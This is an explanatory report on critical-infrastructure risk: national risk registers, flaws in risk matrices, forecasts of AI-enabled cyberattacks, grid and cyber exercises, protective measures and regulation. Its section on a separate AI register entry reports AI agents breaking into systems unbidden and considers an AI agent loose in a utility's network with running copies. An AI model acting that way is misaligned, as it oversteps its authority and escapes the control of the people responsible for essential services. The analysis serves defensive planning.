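In its 2020 national risk analysis, Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection plotted deliberate attacks on a separate chart from natural and technical disasters. It converted damage into Swiss francs and estimated how often each disaster would occur, but for attacks it judged only how plausible they were. This avoids false precision about attacks, but makes it impossible to say whether a cyberattack is a greater risk than an earthquake. A long electricity shortage in winter ranked among the country's greatest risks.

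The United States separates natural hazards from attacks even more sharply. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) National Risk Index estimates the yearly loss from each of 18 natural hazards in every county and adjusts the total for how vulnerable and resilient the community is. GAO's *Disaster Risk*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditors, calls for improvements to the index. Intelligence agencies describe attackers separately, in the Annual Threat Assessment. This year's assessment names China as the most active and persistent cyber threat to American infrastructure networks, according to WaterISAC (2026), a security organisation for water utilities. A county official can therefore look up the expected yearly loss from hurricanes but has no comparable figure for cyberattacks.

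In March 2025, President Trump ordered his staff to develop a national register that would quantify both natural and hostile risks to infrastructure. Such a register would make it possible to compare the two, provided the estimates for attacks were better than guesses. Australia already reviews both together in the Critical Infrastructure Security Centre's *Critical Infrastructure Annual Risk Review* (2025), which covers cyber, supply-chain, physical, natural and personnel risks.

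### The grid industry's priorities

Every two years, a committee that advises the board of NERC, the North American grid reliability body, publishes a list of the main risks to the grid. The committee's members, most of whom work in the industry, combine their own judgement with a survey of other specialists. The 2023 list had five priorities: energy policy, the changing mix of power plants, extreme events, security, and dependence on other infrastructure such as gas pipelines.

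*2025 RISC Report*, a blog post about the latest edition, describes security as both a top risk and one that makes all the others worse. It presents this as a higher ranking for cybersecurity, which seems a little overstated because security was already one of the five top risks in 2023.

The committee's list reflects what worries people who know the grid well. It doesn't estimate how many customers would lose power, so we can't use it to forecast which risk will cause the most power cuts. Weather has caused about 80% of major power cuts in the United States, where no publicly confirmed cyberattack has caused one. Security is on the list because of what an attacker might do, which is a sensible reason to prepare.

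### Surveys and forecasts

For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 experts in August and September 2025 which one risk was most likely to cause a major global crisis in 2026. Economic confrontation between states came first with 18%, followed by armed conflict between states with 14% and extreme weather with 8%. The experts also rated how severe each risk would be over two years and over ten. Cyber insecurity ranked sixth over two years. Harm from AI ranked 30th over two years but fifth over ten, by far the largest rise of any risk.

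These percentages show how many experts chose each risk, not how likely it is. Suppose everyone in a survey believes that a cyberattack has a 12% chance of causing a crisis and a drought has a 10% chance. If they can choose only one, 100% will choose the cyberattack. The categories also overlap. A state's hack of an enemy's power grid could count as cyber insecurity, armed conflict or infrastructure failure. The experts answered before the AI-assisted campaigns of autumn 2026 and the war with Iran, so they may answer differently now.

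A forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a fixed date. Forecasters are calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Surveys of concern can't be checked this way, and people's answers depend partly on recent news and on what they feel able to do about the risk.

In BCI's research, business-continuity professionals said their greatest concerns for the next five to ten years were cybersecurity, climate and AI. Only 3.4% named a pandemic or other disease, although the government gives a catastrophic pandemic a 5% to 25% chance in five years. BCI worries that this leaves businesses unprepared, and it may be right. But a company can do more about its own cybersecurity than about a new virus, so its staff could agree with the government's estimate and still spend more time worrying about cyberattacks.

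The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure by 2028. ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026) describes this as "likely", which means a 55% to 75% chance on the scale British intelligence agencies use. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* gives an earlier and narrower version of this forecast, in which attackers use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. Before that, the NCSC saw a "realistic possibility", or a 40% to 50% chance, that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences did not keep up.

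These are the judgements of one agency, so they have no sample size, and outsiders can't see how much its analysts disagreed. They would also be hard to score, because an AI-assisted theft of emails from an energy company might count as an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure. If so, the forecast may already have come true. A forecast that an AI-enabled attack would cut power to 100,000 customers for a day would be much easier to check, and its probability would surely be much lower. The 55% to 75% chance of some AI-powered attack doesn't conflict with the register's 5% to 25% for a severe cyberattack, because the first figure isn't limited to severe attacks.

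Good forecasters may disagree about rare attacks for a long time before events show who is right. If one puts the annual chance of a long cyber-caused blackout at 2% and another at 6%, the first forecast implies an 82% chance of no such blackout in ten years and the second implies 54%. Ten years without one would favour the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.5. A good record on elections or prices gives some reason to trust a forecaster on rare attacks, though those questions come up much more often.

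### Matrices can put risks in the wrong order

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox published the best-known criticism of risk matrices, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, in 2008. He showed that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, because it treats everything inside a band as equal.

Suppose a "moderate" disaster costs £100 million to £1 billion and a "significant" one costs £1 billion to £10 billion. A flood has a 24% chance of costing £900 million, so the expected loss is £216 million. A cyberattack has a 6% chance of costing £1.1 billion, so the expected loss is £66 million. Both are in the 5% to 25% likelihood band, but the cyberattack is in the higher impact band, so the matrix ranks it above the flood even though its expected loss is less than a third as large.

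Risk matrices can misrank risks systematically when the most damaging events are also the least likely. In one of Cox's examples, likelihood and damage each run from 0 to 1, split into two bands at 0.5, and always add up to 0.75. The matrix rates a risk "medium" if either value is in the upper band and "low" if neither is. A risk with a likelihood of 0.6 and damage of 0.15 is rated "medium", although its expected loss is 0.09. One with a likelihood of 0.4 and damage of 0.35 is rated "low", although its expected loss is 0.14. Every "medium" risk in this example has a smaller expected loss than every "low" one, so choosing between them at random would be better than using the matrix. This matters for ranking blackouts, because small ones are common and huge ones are rare.

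Defenders of matrices reply that governments use them to sort risks into rough groups, not to decide which of two similar risks is worse. The UK's likelihood bands grow about fivefold at each step, which suits risks that range from very rare to fairly common. Officials also publish the percentages along with the scores. Cox worked out rules for designing a matrix that avoids the worst errors. Measures other than expected loss can also be reasonable. A government may care more about one disaster that overwhelms every hospital than about 100 small ones with the same total loss.

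These replies seem good enough to justify using a matrix to choose which emergencies to examine more closely, but they don't justify spending more on the cyberattack than on the flood in the example. To make that spending decision, officials need the estimates themselves and their uncertainty ranges.

### Multiplying is risky when attackers adapt

In another 2008 criticism, Cox objected that the common formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence treats the threat as a fixed number, although attackers respond to what defenders do. The formula for expected harm used earlier to compare AI's effects on an attack has the same structure and the same weakness.

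In a hypothetical case, an attacker makes one attempt a year against one of two waterworks, and a successful attack on either would cost $100 million. The attacker has a 90% chance of choosing the first, where an attack succeeds 60% of the time, and a 10% chance of choosing the second, where it succeeds 50% of the time.

| | Expected loss, first waterworks | Expected loss, second waterworks | Total |
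|---|---|---|---|
| Before any new protection | 90% × 60% × $100m = $54m | 10% × 50% × $100m = $5m | $59m |
| First protected, attacker does not adapt | 90% × 10% × $100m = $9m | $5m | $14m |
| First protected, attacker switches | $0 | 100% × 50% × $100m = $50m | $50m |

The formula predicts that protecting the first waterworks would save $45 million a year, but the saving would be $9 million if the attacker moved to the second.

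Cox also pointed out that multiplying averages gives the wrong result when the factors depend on each other. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an attacker has found a flaw, and the attacker will strike and succeed if they have found it but do nothing otherwise. A defender who estimates a 50% threat and 50% vulnerability would multiply them to get 25%, but the chance of a successful attack is 50%. This error could matter for AI because a model that finds a flaw may make an attack both more likely to happen and more likely to succeed.

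Cox preferred models in which the defender's choices change what the attacker does. In 2010, a US National Research Council committee reached a similar view, finding the Department of Homeland Security's methods adequate for natural disasters but not for terrorism.

Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the use of probabilities the same year, arguing that estimates of terrorism risk are useful if analysts treat them as one input and update them as attackers change. More elaborate models must assume what attackers want and know, and those assumptions may be no easier to check. Many attackers also don't compare targets carefully. Those who look for controllers with factory passwords attack whichever ones they find, so protecting most exposed controllers would probably reduce total harm even if some attackers moved elsewhere.

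Attackers' ability to adapt is also less of a problem for a national risk register than for a utility's budget. The register estimates the chance of a severe attack somewhere in the country, which already accounts for attackers who switch from one town to another. But the same estimates can mislead officials who use them to decide which town to protect.

### Whether AI should have its own entry

The UK government treats AI mainly as something that makes other risks worse. Its risk register covers acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. AI is on a separate list of 26 chronic risks, which are long-term problems that gradually weaken security, the economy or daily life. *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) was the government's first assessment of this kind. Whenever departments update the register, they must show how chronic risks affect the acute risks they are responsible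 for. The 2026 guide gives the example that AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

The evidence from attacks mostly supports this approach. ABC News reports that the NCSC thinks AI is more likely to improve existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities. The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said the refrigerator sabotage in France was not an AI attack. A separate entry for AI-enabled attacks could also lead to double counting. If a severe cyberattack has a 10% chance, and AI would play a material part in half of those cases, a reader who sees separate entries of 10% and 5% might add them to get 15%.

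But wide bands can hide a large increase. AI could quadruple the chance of a cyberattack from 6% to 24% without changing its likelihood score. Small increases across many risks could also go unnoticed. Suppose ten independent risks each have a 2% chance, and AI doubles each to 4%. All ten would stay in the 1% to 5% band, yet the chance that at least one happens would rise from 18% to 34%. If each department looked only at its own score, none would notice. The government could reveal these increases without a new entry by publishing how much of each estimate it attributes to AI.

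A stronger reason for a separate entry is that AI agents sometimes break into systems without anyone telling them to. Neither of the register's methods fits such break-ins well, because the method for attacks starts with a hostile person's intent and the method for accidents relies on past data, of which there is little. When an MP asked in February 2026 whether the next register would include scenarios where people lose control of AI, the minister replied that the government already treated AI as a chronic risk (Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). The July additions that the guide describes include a digital failure and attacks on data centres and water, but not loss of control of AI.

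The case against such an entry is that engineers would restart a power station in much the same way whether a storm, a criminal or an AI agent had stopped it. British planners already prepare for the loss of a service whatever the cause, an approach called all-hazards planning. After an attack by an AI agent, though, somebody would also have to find out which model was responsible, whether other copies were still running, and who had the authority and ability to shut them down. The register already has separate entries for several animal diseases because each needs its own response, and an AI agent loose in a utility's network seems different enough from a human intruder to deserve its own entry too. For attacks that people direct, it makes more sense to keep AI as a factor in the existing entries and state its estimated effect.

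## Exercises and protective measures

Hackers stopped the water treatment plant in Braham, Minnesota, in July 2026, but residents kept their water because the town's tower usually holds a two-day supply, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026). The tower would have helped just as much if a storm had stopped the plant, whereas a firewall might have kept the hackers out but would not help in a storm. The table gives a rough judgement of how much the main preparations could reduce harm from four kinds of hazard.

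| Preparation | Storm or breakdown | Solar storm | Cyberattack | War or sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual operation | Some | Little | A lot | Some |
| Black start plans | A lot | A lot | A lot | Some |
| Local backup power | A lot | A lot | Some | A lot |
| Stored water | A lot | A lot | A lot | Some |
| Food reserves | Some | Some | Some | A lot |
| Spare transformers | Some | A lot | Some | A lot |
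| Separate control networks | None | None | A lot | None |
| Controllers off the internet | None | None | A lot | None |
| Solar storm procedures | None | A lot | None | None |

### Measures that help against several hazards

Manual operation keeps pumps and breakers working when staff can't trust the computers. ASIS International reports that officials in Plymouth, Minnesota, found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewer pumping stations, disconnected the controllers from the mobile network, and ran the sites manually until they had dealt with the breach. During attacks on Danish energy companies in May 2023, one company lost contact with three sites and sent teams to run them by hand, according to a timeline from Idaho National Laboratory. The main limit is staff, because if a crew needed 45 minutes to reach and check each of Plymouth's 16 sites, one round would take 12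 hours.

Stored water gives crews time to make repairs. Braham had two days, while Richmond had about eight hours in January 2025. Utilities can't simply build much bigger tanks, because water that stands too long loses the disinfectant that keeps it safe.

Adding backup generators improves reliability less when they share a fuel supply. Suppose each generator has an 80% chance of running through a two-week power cut. With two generators that fail independently, there is a 96% chance that at least one keeps running. The chance is lower if both depend on the same fuel tanker, because one missed delivery could stop them both.

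Black start plans can fail for a similar reason. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, more than half of the 28 generating units meant to restart the grid after a total blackout had outages or other trouble. Operators never needed them because the grid survived, but the cold that threatened the grid was also disabling generators needed to restart it.

Food reserves give a government time to arrange imports or wait for a harvest. Switzerland requires companies to hold stocks of staples such as rice, sugar and cooking oil that would last the country roughly three to four months. It drew on similar fuel stocks in 2018, when low water on the Rhine delayed barges. Reserves help less in a power cut, because mills and bakeries need electricity to turn grain into bread.

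A utility that loses a large transformer may wait two years or more for a new one. The US National Academies report that the industry has increased its reserves. In a US government trial in 2012, crews moved specially designed transformers from St. Louis to Houston and had them in service in less than a week. NERC's *GridEx II After-Action Report* (2014) advised utilities to consider joining schemes such as the Spare Transformer Equipment Program. Members of that program must sell each other their spares only after a terrorist attack and a presidential declaration of emergency, so they would have no obligation to do so after a solar storm.

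### Measures against one hazard

Separating the control network from the office network forces an intruder to break in twice. Utilities separate them with firewalls or with data diodes, which physically let information flow in only one direction. The Monterrey attacker failed at the second break-in, but one case can't show how often separation works. The barriers can also have flaws; the attackers in Denmark got into companies through their firewalls, and one company did not know it had them.

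Taking controllers off the internet would have blocked the July 2026 water attacks in the form they took. In its guidance of 21 August, CISA tells operators to remove remote access they don't need and to route the rest through a secure gateway (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Warns Water Utilities*). CISA had already advised utilities to keep a clean copy of each controller's program in case an attacker locked them out, and that copy would also help after a lightning strike.

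Utilities reported no equipment outages from recent solar storms, according to Olson's *Monitoring Space Weather Effects on the North American Grid* (2026), a NERC presentation. This is weak evidence that storm procedures, such as cancelling maintenance, are effective, because no storm since 1989 has been as strong as the one that blacked out Quebec that year. Quebec's utility has since fitted many of its long lines with capacitors, which block the nearly steady currents that solar storms induce, even if nobody receives a warning.

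### Limits that no command can override

In cyber-informed engineering, which Idaho National Laboratory helped develop, engineers assume that an intruder will eventually control the computers. They work out what the worst possible command would do and add a physical limit that makes it much less harmful.

If the pump for the caustic chemical at Oldsmar could physically have delivered at most twice the normal dose, changing the setting on a screen could not have raised the dose above that limit. Similarly, a thermal switch wired directly into a freezer's power supply could turn off an overheating unit regardless of the controller's commands.

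These limits also protect against software faults and operators' mistakes. Engineers have relied on pressure-relief valves, which use the same basic idea, since the age of steam. At the Norwegian dam that hackers opened in 2025, the riverbed happened to provide such a limit because it could easily carry the extra water.

There is much less evidence about the cost of adding physical limits throughout an old plant, and these limits can prevent operators from responding to unusual conditions. When a flood muddies the river, a water plant may need three times its normal dose of a chemical, which a pump limited to twice the normal dose couldn't supply. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, has called for at least $3 billion in new federal grants for state and local cybersecurity, including money for manual controls and physical safety mechanisms at water plants.

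### What exercises found

GridEx, which NERC runs every two years, is North America's largest grid security exercise. According to APPA (2025), the association of publicly owned US utilities, more than 370 organisations took part in November 2025, 48% more than in 2023. They practised their emergency plans against a simulated attack by a hostile state.

In one exercise scenario, drones targeted a switchyard at a nuclear power station and a transformer station. Participants noted that government agencies gave different guidance on how utilities could legally detect drones. Under US airspace rules, utilities can deal with a drone only once it is safely on the ground, which a NERC vice-president told Utility Dive was "often too late". Utilities can't solve this through exercises, so NERC asked the US and Canadian governments to clarify what technology and help are available.

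Earlier GridEx exercises found weaknesses in the connections between industries. Participants in GridEx VI, held in 2021, agreed that losing communications "would essentially halt the grid restoration process", according to Utility Dive. After the 2023 exercise, the organisers reported less coordination with water utilities than they had expected, according to WaterISAC.

NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, CCDCOE, uses working equipment in its annual exercise, Locked Shields. In April 2026, 16 teams from 41 nations defended a fictional country against about 8,000 attacks over two days (CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026)). The SANS Institute supplied a power generation system with 69 physical industrial devices and connected it to CCDCOE's transmission system. Players could see turbines slow down and breakers open, according to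 Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise*. If one team's generator failed, its neighbours also ran short of power.

The teams had to keep the power on with attackers already inside the network. Some brought their own tools for inspecting industrial traffic, while others had to learn during the exercise what they couldn't safely do to a running plant. SANS, which sells this kind of training, says the players improve every year and kept the system running, but it gives no figures for how many teams lost power or for how long.

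SANS says almost all the players are military and most don't normally work with industrial controls. A CCDCOE representative told Rozouvan (2026, *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise*) that players generally come from the military, government and private companies. If SANS is right, the exercise is better evidence about the people a government might send to help a utility than about the engineers who would restart its plant.

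SANS restored every component overnight before the teams returned, but a burned-out transformer cannot be replaced or repaired that quickly. The attacks also came unusually fast, with 500 per team in two days if the 8,000 were spread evenly. Volt Typhoon, by contrast, stayed inside one small American utility for around 300 days. A two-day exercise is a poor test of whether defenders would notice such a patient intruder, and no exercise can show how often real attacks will happen. Exercises are better at revealing plans that fail under pressure. Idaho National Laboratory's *Does practice make perfect?* describes this problem, drawing on full-scale exercises on power systems.

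### AI for defenders, and equipment that is hard to update

The CCDCOE representative said the newest lesson from Locked Shields 2026 was that language models had become "a massive force multiplier" for both attackers and defenders. Pihelgas, who works for the software company Dynatrace, took part in the March rehearsal and belongs to a research team that tests defensive AI agents in these exercises. The agents sort alerts and pick out the incidents most likely to interrupt a service. In one experiment, agents on several computers each found the same flaw at slightly different times, and could have found it much faster if they had shared their findings. Defenders also have to avoid causing outages, which could happen if they disconnect a controller that a pump needs.

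AI can fix software flaws as well as find them. In the final of a US government contest in August 2025, autonomous AI systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that organisers had added to open-source software, and fixed 43. Models have improved a great deal since then, but plants still have to install a fix before it protects them.

Many old controllers no longer get updates, and others can be updated only during a planned shutdown. In POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), the equipment manufacturer Siemens Energy says that AI can exploit a flaw in 15 minutes, while utilities take months to recover. The company has a commercial interest in the problem, but exploiting a flaw does take less time than recovering from the attack.

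Finding flaws faster can lengthen the repair backlog. Suppose a plant learns of ten flaws a year and installs updates once a year. Each flaw waits six months on average, so about five are unpatched at any time. If AI quadrupled discoveries, about 20 would be unpatched. The flaws existed before anyone found them, but a published fix can show attackers where to look. A plant that can't update a controller can put a gateway in front of it or add a physical limit, and test the protection with simulated attacks like those on the model water treatment plant.

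### Which rules are binding

Companies that run North America's power plants and high-voltage lines must follow NERC's reliability standards, and can face large fines in the United States if they don't. The cyber standards require companies to test their incident response plans at least once every 15 months, or every 36 months for lower-impact systems. Taking part in GridEx can help them meet this requirement, according to Graham's *GridEx VIII*.

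Other NERC standards require procedures for solar storms and a check on how the grid would cope with a 100-year storm. The main benchmark is an electric field of 8 volts per kilometre, before adjustment for latitude and local rock. That figure is an average over a wide area, and Oughton and colleagues calculated a peak of about 25 volts per kilometre. Local distribution networks, the part of the grid that hackers attacked in Ukraine in 2015, mostly fall outside NERC's standards.

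US water utilities have weaker duties. A 2018 law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyberattacks and natural hazards, and to write emergency plans. They must certify to the EPA that they have done this, but the law doesn't make them fix every weakness they find. Braham is too small for the law to apply. *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (Willson, 2026) reports that opposition from Republican states and industry groups defeated a 2023 EPA attempt to require cybersecurity checks.

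Two Democratic senators, Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar, introduced the *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* in August. The bill would let the EPA order utilities to fix weaknesses and require cybersecurity evaluations at large ones. The *Summary Water Cyber Shield Act* (2026), from Schiff's office, describes standards that vary by type of system. SecurityWeek's *US Water Systems Get Cyber Boost From New Senate Bill* reports that the bill would authorise $300 million a year. That is about $6,000 a year for each of the roughly 50,000 community water systems, so the money would have to go mainly to the systems that need it most.

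Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the committee considering the Water Cyber Shield Act, has argued that utilities need more resources. An earlier bipartisan bill would offer grants and training, according to Senator Cotton's office. Dahvid Schloss, a security executive quoted in TechRadar's *Is the new Water Cyber Shield Act too little, too late*, expects the new bill to fail, as several earlier water cybersecurity bills did.

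The EU's NIS2 directive covers energy, drinking water and food companies, generally those with at least 50 employees. They must manage their cyber risks and warn the authorities within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident. For the most important companies, the maximum fine is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A companion directive covers other hazards, including floods and sabotage. NIS2's food rules apply to wholesalers and factories but not ordinary shops. Many of the French businesses whose refrigerators failed in October were therefore probably not covered.

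Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will require manufacturers to provide security updates, normally for at least five years, but a commercial freezer can easily last longer.

American utilities want Congress to renew a 2015 law that protects companies from legal liability when they share information about cyber threats. The law was due to expire in December 2026 (Geller, 2026, *Electric utilities join industries urging renewal of cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

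### The case for planning against all hazards

The main argument for all-hazards planning is that people need water, heat and food whatever has interrupted the supply. In 2005, the US Congress's auditors found that 30 of 36 essential capabilities for emergency responders were common to terrorist attacks and to natural or accidental disasters. Measures that help with both are useful even if nobody can predict how often attacks will happen. As head of NERC, Robb told Congress in *Winter Storm Fern Lessons* (2026) that balancing supply and demand remained the central challenge for grid reliability. More reserve capacity would therefore be useful even without an attack.

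The US government has shifted its cybersecurity strategy from prevention towards resilience, according to *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says* (Geller, 2026).

In this invented example, a water utility can afford one of two projects. One, a bigger tank and training in manual operation, would halve the harm from any long failure. The other, separating the control network, would stop 90% of cyberattacks but do nothing about storms. Storms stop the plant once every 10 years and cyberattacks once every 50, and each stoppage causes $20 million of harm.

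The tank and training would save $1.2 million a year, and separating the network would save $360,000. Separation would be the better choice only if cyberattacks happened more often than about once every eight years.

However, an attacker who had studied the utility could drain the tank first or strike when half the crew was away. If the tank and training then reduced the harm from attacks by only a tenth, separation would be the better choice when attacks came more often than about every 16 years. Recovery also differs, because a storm moves on, but an intruder may still be in the network when engineers try to restart the plant.

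A good all-hazards plan can deal with much of the threat from AI-enabled attacks. A utility can keep some valves and pumps that staff can operate without a network, and hold exercises in which someone deliberately attacks the backups. After an attack, it can check its computers before reconnecting them. It rarely has to choose between measures that protect against many hazards and those specific to attacks, since changing a factory password costs almost nothing compared with building a new tank.
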